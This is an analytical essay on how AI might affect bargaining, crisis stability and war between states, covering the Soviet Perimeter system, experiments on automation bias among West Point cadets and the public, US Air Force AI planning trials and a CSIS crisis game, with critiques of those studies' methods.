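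The quality of a state's AI is private information. Analysts can count a rival's tanks in a photograph but cannot see how good its targeting software is. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to a conflict between people and machines, and gives the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities as one reason bargaining might fail. Two states unsure of each other's software have the same problem.

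Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that people tend to overrate a new technology early on and may underrate it later. Suppose A's true chance of winning a war is 0.5, and each side believes that its new software adds 0.12 to its own chance. A then estimates its chance at 0.62 while B puts it at 0.38, so the gap is 0.24 and there is no deal. Deception can have the same effect, even if no one intends it to. If B hides missiles to fight better in a war, A's software will overestimate A's chances, which makes war more likely.

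*Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) cites research by Tchaouchev on a possible parallel from the fifteenth century, when uncertainty about cannon fuelled conflict until their use in battle made states' beliefs converge.

Their own model concerns a less obvious danger, that a state may learn more about itself. One state, B, can pay to learn how well a war would go for it, for instance through secret exercises. The other state, A, then makes a single offer without knowing whether B has done so. Software that simulates a war would serve the same purpose and would probably be cheaper.

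The earlier numbers show how this can go wrong. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.5 and its cost of war is 0.1, while B's cost is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 0.2. If neither side knows B's cost, A offers B 0.4, and B accepts because it would get 0.4 from a war on average. If B can find out its cost with almost no effort, it will, and A knows this. A's best offer is then 0.45, which B refuses whenever its cost is below 0.05, a one-in-four chance.

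The risk is higher still when the cost of learning is moderate. If finding out costs B 0.03, B does not do it and there is no war. At 0.02, B finds out about 70 percent of the time. A cannot tell whether B has found out, and lowers its offer to about 0.41 in the hope that B has not. The chance of war is then about 32 percent. At 0.005 it is back to 25 percent. Lowering the cost of self-assessment could therefore take two rational governments from no risk of war to a serious one. This result depends on how much B has to learn. Gibilisco and colleagues find that when uncertainty is large compared with the costs of war, learning can keep the peace, because a state that discovers it is weak accepts a poor offer it would otherwise have refused.

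AI advisers can cause a similar problem. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes games between an attacker and a defender in which the defender has an AI adviser that knows the true situation. The adviser can make matters worse unless it can commit beforehand to keeping quiet. Without that commitment, its silence is not credible, because once it knows the situation, it has a reason to share what it knows.

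### First strikes and fast decisions

Even if both sides agree on p, a deal can fail because each would gain by attacking first. If striking first adds f to a state's chance of winning, A wins with probability p + f if it attacks first and p − f if B does. A will keep the peace only if its share is at least p + f − a, and B only if A's share is at most p − f + b. Both conditions can hold only if 2f is no more than a + b. If p is 0.5 and war costs each side 0.1, then with f = 0.05 any share for A from 0.45 to 0.55 can keep the peace. With f = 0.15, A would need at least 0.55 and B would allow at most 0.45, so no division would keep both from attacking.

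There would still be ways to divide the stakes that both sides preferred to war, because they cannot both strike first. But neither could trust the other to keep the agreement. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

In the model, speed matters only if it changes f, a or b, although many writers on military AI worry that it will make crises more dangerous by speeding up decisions. A fast attack raises f if it destroys the victim's forces before they can respond, while fast warning lowers f by giving ships time to leave port and aircraft time to take off before the missiles arrive. Better software may speed up both attack and warning, so its effect on f depends on whether it helps attackers more than defenders.

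Horowitz writes that fear of losing a war fought at machine speed could push a nuclear state to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, or to authorise commanders in advance to fire. Horowitz adds that software that recognised a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think.

In 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told a researcher for a Pentagon contractor how much time Soviet leaders had to respond to an American missile attack (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*). He said satellites could detect a launch about 30 minutes before impact, but the military did not consider an attack confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first one landed. The order to fire then took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, so the leadership could take more than 10 minutes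 to decide, longer than a slower system would have allowed.

Nuclear weapons usually make the first-strike condition easy to meet. If a war would cost each side as much as the whole prize, a + b is 2, while 2f cannot exceed 1 when p is 0.5. This holds only if the victim can retaliate, because a first strike that destroyed the victim's weapons would raise f and greatly reduce the attacker's costs. Horowitz therefore puts most weight on whether a country trusts its retaliatory forces to survive. In the Texas National Security Review interview *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, he said he was less worried about the United States than about countries such as North Korea, which may fear losing their leaders before those leaders can give an order.

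AI could make retaliatory forces easier to find, with drones following mobile launchers and seabed sensors listening for submarines. Horowitz doubts that this will work well enough soon. A launcher can move after a drone finds it but before a weapon arrives, and an attacker would have to destroy nearly all the launchers at once. Tracking submarines would take a huge number of sensors, better batteries and better software.

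But leaders act on how large they think the advantage of striking first is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that fears of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis even if the fears were unjustified. Fearon thinks that first-strike advantages mostly make other causes of war worse, by narrowing the range of settlements both sides would accept. European leaders in 1914 apparently held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. That example is less reassuring for AI, because a rival's software may improve within months, and a peace that lasted under the old first-strike advantage is poor evidence about the new one.

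The model also leaves out wars that nobody chooses, where speed is more clearly dangerous. Erskine and Miller give the examples of autonomous vehicles whose encounters escalate and automated responses to cyber attacks. Two such systems could be exchanging fire before either government has made an offer, even if many deals were available.

### Promises that power makes hard to keep

A government may also fight now because of what it expects the other to demand once the balance of power has changed. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.5 today and will be 0.8 in a few years because it is ahead in AI. B can fight now and expect 0.4. If it waits, A will be able to demand a share of 0.9, which leaves B with 0.1 from then on. A would willingly promise to demand less, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was stronger. Robert Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power like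 this explain several of the ways bargaining breaks down.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, look for ways the United States could make such a promise believable if it had AI far more powerful than anyone else's. It could stake its reputation on a public vow, but this would reassure rivals only if an aggressive American government would lose more by breaking the vow than it could gain by dominating them, and that gain might be enormous. The officials who made the vow might also have left office or changed their minds by the time it mattered. Patell and Guest think reassuring rivals would be easier if they were unsure that AI would bring such dominance, because partial reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that policymakers may dismiss the prospect as science fiction, which would lower the risk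 of a preventive war.

### Delegated threats

A threat, like a promise, can be hard to believe because the side that made it may not want to carry it out when the time comes. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), pointed out that a negotiator can gain by having fewer choices. A government that stations its own troops on a threatened island, or makes a vow its leader would lose office for breaking, finds it harder to back down, so a rival has more reason to believe it will fight.

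Some threats are still too terrible to be believed. Suppose each side would lose 1 in a nuclear war, and B is trying to take a further 0.1 from A. A's threat to start such a war is not credible, because A would lose ten times as much by carrying it out as it would save. Schelling's answer was a "threat that leaves something to chance". A can send warships into a crowded strait, where there is perhaps a 7 percent chance that an accident or a frightened captain starts the war. A's expected loss is 0.07, which is less than the 0.1 it would keep. B faces the same expected loss, so it should back down if the gain is worth only 0.05 to it.

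Delegating a threat to a machine can make a crisis easier or harder to settle. A leader who has vowed to fight may decide at the last moment that embarrassment is better than war, but a machine with orders to fire if a ship crosses a line will not reconsider, which makes the threat more believable. The machine may also malfunction, which adds an element of chance. But the threat is also hard to take back. If a ship with a broken engine drifts over the line, the machine could start a war that neither side wanted. Schelling saw a similar trap in bargaining by letter, where each party may sign a binding commitment before the other's arrives, leaving them bound to incompatible positions. Two governments that set up automatic threats in the same week could fall into the same trap.

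An automated threat can deter a rival only if the rival knows about the machine and believes that nobody will overrule it. Announcing the machine is not enough, because a bluffing government would do the same. Any government would like to keep a hidden override, to get the benefit of the threat without the danger, and the rival will suspect this. Opening the system to inspection might convince the rival, but it would also show the rival how to trick or disable it. Researchers have run surveys on whether automated nuclear threats are more credible than ordinary ones.

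### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system came close to a delegated threat. It was meant to ensure that Soviet missiles would fire even if an American attack had killed the leadership. Bruce Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and described how it worked in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993). In a crisis, the general staff would send a message containing part of the launch codes to a radio station near Moscow. If instruments there detected nuclear explosions nearby and a break in contact with the general staff, the station would order the launch of special rockets. These would fly over the missile fields for half an hour, transmitting the signal to fire. A small team at the station had to carry out some mechanical steps, but the crews at the missile sites had nothing to do.

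Those involved disagree about how automatic the system was. Korobushin said that a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would have set it off without anyone pushing a button. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) notes that another general, Andrian Danilevich, said the Soviets had explored automatic triggers but stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable, while several other interviewees said the trigger was deployed. The writer David Hoffman, quoted in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, also believes that the Soviets rejected a fully automatic version. According to Horowitz, most accounts have the system passing launch authority to local commanders if the general staff did not respond. These are recollections of a secret system, and they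 may describe different designs.

Perimeter could not convince the Americans that the Soviets had tied their own hands, because the Soviets kept it secret. Hoffman and others say the Soviets feared that the United States would try to disable it. American intelligence tracked one exercise of the system on November 13, 1984, when the Soviets fired two missiles 40 minutes apart, but at the time it looked like an unremarkable test. So a rival may not recognize a delegated threat even when it observes a test of the system.

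Perimeter makes more sense as a way of reducing the pressure to fire quickly. Leaders who are confident that their missiles will retaliate after their own deaths can wait to see whether a warning is false. This did not require the Americans to know about the system. But keeping the system secret gave up part of the possible benefit, because an American planner who hoped to win by killing the Soviet leadership would still have overestimated the advantage of striking first.

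When asked whether an earthquake could set off the system, Korobushin said it was not switched on and would be activated only in a crisis. This is only partly reassuring, since a crisis is when a false alarm would do the most harm. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly increased in a nuclear crisis. He added that the United States had its own version, with more people and fewer gadgets. From the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

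Perimeter did not use machine learning. A modern version could weigh far more evidence than light, radiation and pressure, which might reduce false alarms. It would also be harder for a rival to inspect, and harder for its owners to test because there are no real nuclear attacks for it to learn from.

### Reading signals

Governments that cannot share their secrets try to convince each other with signals. Fearon shows why words alone do little. If state A demanded less whenever state B announced that it would fight, B would make the announcement whether or not it meant it, and A would learn nothing. A signal is informative if a bluffing state would be reluctant to send it, as with mobilising troops. But such signals often work by creating a real risk of war.

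Erskine and Miller's underwater vehicle, which cannot recognise a warning shot, would increase that risk. To respond properly, a machine has to detect the shot, distinguish a deliberate miss from bad aim, and have some option besides firing back or carrying on. A ship's crew would consider how far away the shell landed, whether a radio call came first and whether the other ship then stopped firing. Software that sorts contacts only into hostile and harmless has no category for a warning. A current language model given a written account of the incident would very likely identify the warning, since many books describe warning shots. Researchers have begun to study how models signal in simulated crises. The vehicle's difficulty is partly a design problem, because its makers have to give it the relevant information and time to use it.

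A warning shot at a crewed ship relies on the crew's fear of the next shot. An uncrewed vessel has no crew to frighten, and its owner risks only money. Uncrewed escorts are also a weaker signal of willingness to fight than crewed ones, because a government with no intention of fighting could send them without risking lives. But the other side can sink one without killing anybody, which may give both governments another chance to stop.

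Governments could agree on some conventions before a crisis. Horowitz proposes an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea. According to the Belfer Center's *AI and Geopolitics*, which summarises a Harvard study group he addressed, it would set rules for autonomous systems in peacetime and standard procedures for calming dangerous encounters. Such an agreement would help most with accidents, where neither side has a reason to mislead the other.

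In Fearon's model, a government's suspicion that a machine wrote a private assurance should make little difference to whether it believes the message, because such assurances carry little weight whoever drafts them. On July 21, 1914, for example, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had written three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Leaders have also long signed letters that officials wrote for them. A public threat has force because abandoning it would hurt the leader. This can also be true of a threat drafted by a machine if the leader signs it openly, but abandoning it would hurt less if the leader could later blame the software. Forgery is probably a bigger worry, since a rival that receives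 convincing fakes every day may hesitate over a genuine message. Governments therefore need a secure line and a person at each end who can confirm that a message is genuine.

People cause several of these failures without any help from machines. The interviews that Burr and Savranskaya published contain many examples of misread signals. Soviet officers saw in satellite photographs that American missile silos were lightly protected and close together, and concluded that the missiles were for a first strike. American analysts exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how strongly the prospect of nuclear war deterred the Soviet leadership. The interviews rely on the memories of old men, and the Pentagon official who sponsored the study did not accept all of its conclusions, but the misreading on both sides is well supported.

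Horowitz argues that a military AI system should be compared with whoever did the job before. He points out that human operators train on simulated missile attacks, the same simulations that critics object to using for launch-detection software. There is still a strong case for keeping a person involved where the machine and the person make different mistakes. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction, whereas a second copy of the same software would have confirmed the attack.

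## Experiments on people who receive advice from a machine

Someone who checks a machine's warnings, as Petrov did in 1983, can err by believing a false one (automation bias) or dismissing a true one (algorithm aversion). Armed forces have made both errors. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two Patriot missile accidents that killed three people in 2003. The system's automated identification had failed, and its crews habitually relied on the automated settings. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

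Accidents cannot show how often people make either mistake, because nobody records the times a crew handled the advice well. In an experiment, researchers decide when the advice is wrong and can count how often people follow or reject it.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who also studies military AI, devised a test in which respondents look at a picture of an aircraft and decide whether it belongs to their own country or to an enemy. They judge by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. Respondents first complete five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the ten real rounds that follow, part of the aircraft is obscured and they have seven or ten seconds to answer. After each answer, a supposed team member usually gives an opinion, and the respondent can keep the answer or change it.

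The survey software randomly chose whether this team member was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the opinion was right or wrong, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. One of the nine versions gave no advice. The question had two possible answers and the advice was right only half the time, so it carried no information, regardless of the adviser's description. Respondents could not have known this, but in the first five real rounds they could always work out the answer from the picture, so the test measures whether people trust what they can see.

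In May 2025, Kahn and Horowitz worked with Laura Resnick Samotin of West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to give this test to cadets there. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey in return for bonus points worth 0.1 percent of the course total. The researchers compared them with the 702 respondents to a 2022 survey in nine countries who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

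| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Followed wrong advice, share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, predicted rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 | 718 |

The two sets of percentages for following wrong advice have different denominators. The lower percentages are shares of all the easier trials in which an AI gave advice, including those in which the advice was right. The higher ones come from a statistical model that uses only the trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in it. The two sets are consistent, since halving the lower set's denominators gives 143 of 796 trials (18 percent) for the public and 20 of 258 (just under 8 percent) for the cadets. The higher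 percentages are more useful because they show how often people followed bad advice when they got it. The cadets' figure rests on only 20 cases, but the ranges of uncertainty do not overlap (4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public).

### The doubtful figure for algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. They conclude that people are much more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice, but the trial counts cast doubt on this conclusion.

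The researchers say they analyzed only trials in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer. That should leave about half the trials, however skilled the respondents were, because the advice was right or wrong at random. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine versions, there should be about 1,560 trials with AI advice and about 780 with contradictory advice. The published total is 1,592. For the cadets, the expected numbers are about 524 and 262, and the published total is 516. The totals therefore seem to include every trial with AI advice, even those in which the respondent was already right and the AI agreed. Respondents in those trials had no reason to switch, but those who kept their answers were apparently counted as rejecting correct advice. If so, the 45 percent figure is not a rate of algorithm aversion.

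A rough estimate, however, suggests that the cadets were fairly good at telling helpful corrections from harmful ones, though they refused half of the helpful ones. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right. If they did as well in the easier real rounds, then in the 258 or so trials with correct advice they began with a wrong answer about 59 times and switched to the right one in about 29 of those, or half. In the trials with wrong advice, they began with the right answer about 199 times and abandoned it 20 times, or a tenth. The same calculation implies that the public accepted harmful corrections more readily than helpful ones, which is hard to believe, so practice scores are probably a poor guide to initial accuracy in the real rounds for at least one of the groups.

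### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better judges of advice, though they say they cannot prove this. Neither background in AI nor attitudes toward it predicted who would follow wrong advice after their model accounted for the difference between cadets and the public, so there is little support for the suggested effect of exposure to AI.

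Skill at the task may explain more. The public got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, about what guessing would produce. People who are guessing have no particular reason to prefer their first answer to an adviser's, so they can switch without having much faith in machines. The model adjusts for practice scores, which make no difference, but five two-way questions are a crude measure of skill. The groups also differed in that 72 percent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 percent of the public, and the cadets attended an American academy while the public came from nine countries. The surveys were three years apart, and chatbots came into everyday use in that time. The cadets may also have tried harder because their course director had sent them the survey.

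The test may not measure anything specific to machines. Cadets changed their answers after 6.5 percent of AI opinions and 6.1 percent of human ones, and for the public the figures were 12.1 and 11.1 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. The description of the adviser did affect the cadets. They switched nearly twice as often when told it had been through extensive testing, which Kahn and colleagues treat as a sign of well-calibrated trust. This was a sensible response to what the cadets had been told, but the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other, so the result also shows that a reassuring label can increase reliance without any improvement in the advice.

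The test also could not detect the other kind of automation bias, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Respondents who received no advice could not revise their answers. In the blockade, an officer with this bias would fail to look at a freighter because the software had not flagged it.

### A little knowledge of AI

In their original survey, Horowitz and Kahn questioned about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, although the Chinese and Russian samples were urban. They scored each person's background in AI from quiz questions, familiarity with the subject and experience of using it. With other characteristics held constant, people with the least background changed their answers after 20 percent of AI opinions, compared with 25 percent for people with a modest background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz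 and Kahn attribute the higher rate among people with a modest background to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

These rates count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a higher rate means more reliance but not necessarily more mistakes. Only 25 of more than 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly, so the right-hand end of the curve is based on few people. The researchers measured people's knowledge rather than assigning it, so something else about the well-informed respondents may explain their behaviour.

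A smaller result in the same study is more informative about the quality of people's choices. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, those with little background in AI improved their choices about half the time when they changed them on an algorithm's advice, while those with a lot of background did so nearly 70 percent of the time. Together, the two results suggest that a short introductory course could make officials rely on AI more before it makes them any better at spotting the AI's errors. Nobody in the survey took such a course, so this is a guess.

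### What officers say they would trust

Cadets are far junior to the people who advise presidents. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of more senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whose students the armed forces will draw their generals and admirals. Lushenko's earlier article on the same survey, *Trust but Verify* (Modern War Institute), reports nearly one hundred usable responses.

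Each officer read nine short descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war. The survey software randomly varied nine features, including the system's purpose, its precision, how autonomously it operated, how many civilians died and which rules governed it. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to 0–1. Because the features varied independently, he could estimate how much each one changed the rating.

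Civilian deaths had the largest effect on the officers' trust, which was 0.31 lower at the highest number of deaths than at the lowest. The highest precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none. Average trust was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. The officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so trust did not simply rise with human control. Whether China, Russia or an ally also had the technology made no clear difference.

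Lushenko presents this as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but the officers read about a technology used for strikes, protection, intelligence collection or relaying messages, not about an adviser to a president or a general. The earlier article described the same survey as a study of partnership with machines on the battlefield, which fits the questions better. Lushenko argues that senior officers would apply similar standards at every level, but his survey does not test that. The descriptions also stated how many people had died, which an officer would not know when deciding whether to rely on a system.

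Saying that one trusts a system is also different from relying on it. The officers' preference for shared control could even backfire if human approval makes a system seem safe and each person checks it less. The survey cannot show whether this happens. In a follow-up a month later, nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares university students for commissions, trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did, so young officers may not be naturally sceptical. The cadets were also more willing to accept inaccurate technologies, particularly when these contributed a lot to the mission. Either the West Point cadets are unusual, or people who say they would tolerate an inaccurate machine still check its answer when the evidence is in front of them.

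### Battle plans against the clock

In 2025, the US Air Force tested AI on tasks closer to staff work in three Las Vegas trials called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each, developers built tools for one part of battle planning and tested them with serving operators.

Breaking Defense (2025) reported the Air Force's claim that AI made planning seven times faster without increasing mistakes in the April trial, which involved American and Canadian personnel. In July, crews with AI tools competed against crews without them to match a weapon to a target. The software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. But The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quoted Major General Robert Claude, a senior member of the team that ran the trials, as saying that not all of the machine's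 plans were workable. One kind of error was choosing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

In the September trial, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan airstrikes, find new bases for aircraft and protect a disabled ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that people took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, 48 percent of which were "viable and tactically valid". The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action met that standard. Henley does not explain how the evaluators defined the standard, how many plans they scored or whether they knew which ones came from a machine.

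The comparison is lopsided because it sets the best tool's score, 97 percent, against the 48 percent for the people as a whole. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, listed further reservations in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their usual training. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. The people and the tools received about 20 pages of background documents. The people tended to forget them under pressure, while the company with the best tool had reorganised them beforehand so that its software could read them. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's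 planning model.

Some of these reservations matter less in a crisis, which would also be stressful and unfamiliar. The preparation of the data is a more serious problem, because reports in a real crisis arrive incomplete, contradictory and in the wrong format.

The tools produce plans quickly, but crews then have to check them. In the July trial, DefenseScoop reported, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour and ranked them by how well they fitted the commander's intent. No crew could read roughly 300 solutions per problem, so the ranking determined which ones anyone would consider. Even with ten plans, a crew that spent two minutes checking each would need 20 minutes, longer than the operators took to write three of their own. Checking can be worthwhile, though a crew that reads only the top-ranked plan may miss faults that affect many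 others. For one company, fixing a single fault would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

The series continued with a larger trial in May 2026. Ohlund said that early results again showed much faster decisions, although the analysis was still under way (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes another DASH trial, which the Air Force reported in September. A crew led by a Space Force officer tried a further set of tools while researchers measured the participants' workload.

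### Whether the pair beats the better partner

The best-known DASH result compares people working without AI with software working without people. Governments that promise augmentation need to know instead how a person using the machine compares with each of them alone. Lushenko cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), which makes this comparison across 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. It also did worse on tasks that involved making a decision than on tasks that involved creating something.

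A calculation with the cadets' rough rates shows how this can happen. Suppose a person is right 70 percent of the time and a machine 90 percent, on questions with two answers, and that their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 63 percent of questions, only the machine on 27 percent, and only the person on 7 percent. If the person accepts half of the machine's helpful corrections and a tenth of its harmful ones, the pair is right 63 + 13.5 + 6.3, or about 83 percent of the time, which is much better than the person alone but clearly worse than the machine. If the person is instead right 90 percent of the time and the machine 70, the same habits give the pair a score of about 91 percent, slightly better than the person alone. In the first case, the person would have to accept more than three-quarters of the machine's helpful corrections, while still refusing nine out of ten harmful ones,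 just to match the machine alone.

So the same degree of caution that lets a person improve a weak machine's results leads the person to worsen a strong machine's results. This supports Hill and Gerras better than their analogy with the chocolate factory does, because it does not depend on anyone being rushed. It does not show that a person should step aside in a decision about war. The calculation treats every error as equally bad and does not consider who answers for the result. The pooled studies also date from 2020 to mid-2023, and few concerned anything like a military crisis.

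People and machines may work together better on planning than on recognition, since planning is partly creative. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an air controller in the September trial, told Henley that some of the machine's plans were "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew something to build on. No published DASH result yet shows whether the plans crews finished this way were better than those the best tool produced alone.

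### From ten seconds to a crisis

The aircraft test resembles the early steps of a crisis, when an analyst labels ships in a photograph or decides whether a radar track is hostile. Its findings that some people give up a correct answer after bad advice, and that trained people do so less, are directly relevant to those steps. The test is less informative about whether to send an escort, because the picture of the aircraft contains the right answer and no document contains the right response to a blockade. The errors in the experiment were also random, whereas in a crisis a rival may have arranged the evidence so that the machine errs at the worst moment.

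The adviser in the test gave a one-word verdict and no reasons. A current language model can set out its evidence, answer objections and revise its view, which might expose a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that prompting users to check an output independently is the most effective protection. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

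Experience with a system may have the same effect. A review of earlier experiments, which Kahn and colleagues also cite, found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Henley reports that the operators' trust rose steadily during the two-week September trial. In a crisis, a government would probably be using a system that had been right for months to assess a situation unlike any the system had handled before.

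It is less clear whether leaders would rely on AI too much or too little. Erskine and Miller expect them to defer to it, but Horowitz and Kahn note research finding that people become warier of algorithms as the stakes rise. The experiments cannot settle this because participants risked no more than a few marks or a bad score in an exercise.

The respondents in the aircraft test also answered alone, with the picture in front of them. A leader usually hears a conclusion from an official who heard it from someone else, and the officers who received the false report about the Chinese ship were in a similar position. None of these experiments tested whether people catch a machine's mistake after a colleague has passed it on as ordinary intelligence.

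## Crisis games and surveys with security professionals

Unlike the cadets' judgments of aircraft pictures, a response to a missile strike on an ally can't be scored as right or wrong, so researchers look at what people choose and whether the choice changes when AI is involved. In crisis games, players act for a government over several rounds. In survey experiments, respondents read one of several versions of a crisis and say what they would do. Most of the participants in the studies below have worked in security or government for years.

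### A game against a scripted rival

In early 2023, Benjamin Jensen and two colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran a game with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, published in 2024, describes the design and results. The players acted for Green, a nuclear-armed state whose treaty ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. The organisers invented the countries so that players would be less likely to act out their existing views of China.

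The organisers randomly assigned the players to two groups, which met in separate rooms. Both groups received the same briefing on the military balance and Green's aims, and only the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI differed. One group learned that Purple's AI was roughly equal to Green's. The other knew that Purple had such systems but not how much it relied on them.

In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24. The menu had six each of diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures, graded from 1 (mild) to 6 (severe). In the second round, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four of Green's military advisers and up to 20 of Orange's personnel. In the third, Purple attacked Orange's leaders and Green's own satellites, warning radars and airfields, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck again.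 In both later rounds, players chose a military response and which part of Purple's network of sensors, computers and weapons to hit, and they scored the risk of nuclear escalation. The organisers had written Purple's moves beforehand, so it escalated every time regardless of what the players did.

Players who knew the state of Purple's AI and players who did not behaved alike on most measures. The two groups did not differ significantly in their mix of responses, the average severity of those responses, the parts of Purple's network they wanted to attack, or their estimates of nuclear risk. Their signals in the first round looked different, with the informed group choosing the mildest measures 10 times and the uninformed group 4 times. Level 3 measures, which CSIS interprets as probing the rival, made up 36 percent of the informed group's choices and 60 percent of the uninformed group's.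 In the third round, the uninformed group chose a significantly harder conventional response, arguing that Green had to escalate to end the fighting. The informed group preferred limited strikes that would leave Purple a way out.

### Whether the game clears AI of blame

CSIS concluded that AI "does not pose risks on its own" and that the danger probably lies in how people interact with it during a crisis. The game's design cannot support the first claim, because both groups faced a rival with AI. Testing whether AI makes a crisis more dangerous would require a group whose rival had none, which CSIS lists among the improvements for future games. Purple's AI also existed only as a description in a briefing, so it could not misread a warning or fire too early. The organisers varied what the players knew, so the game tested whether ignorance about a rival's AI makes people more aggressive.

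It was a weak test even of that. If 30 percent of informed officials and 70 percent of uninformed ones would choose a severe response, a game with 14 people in each group would fail to detect the difference about half the time. The lack of a significant difference in nuclear risk estimates is therefore only mildly reassuring.

The differences that did appear are also uncertain. The 36 and 60 percent are shares of choices, and they imply about 39 choices in each group, or three from each of 13 players, so the figures seem to leave out a few of the 29 players. If each choice were a separate decision, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. The true probability is probably higher, because each player made three choices, the players in a room discussed the crisis together, and the analysts could have singled out any of six levels of severity. The harder response in round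 three was the only significant result among six comparisons. Even if the briefing had no effect, six independent tests at the usual standard would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time.

The round-three result is more believable than those odds suggest, because bargaining theory gives a reason to expect it. The quality of a state's AI is private information, and players who could not judge how Purple would make decisions tended to target its retaliatory weapons. Experts in the Carnegie Endowment's blockade exercise (2024) had a related difficulty, since they could not tell whether a move by an automated China was deliberate or a malfunction.

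Another problem is that the rival, Purple, followed a script. Players saw a missile strike in round two whether their signal in round one was mild or harsh, so they could not learn whether restraint worked or probing provoked Purple. By the third round, everyone had watched diplomacy fail. A script is a reasonable way to bring all the players to the same point in a war, but it does not show how often a crisis involving AI would get that far.

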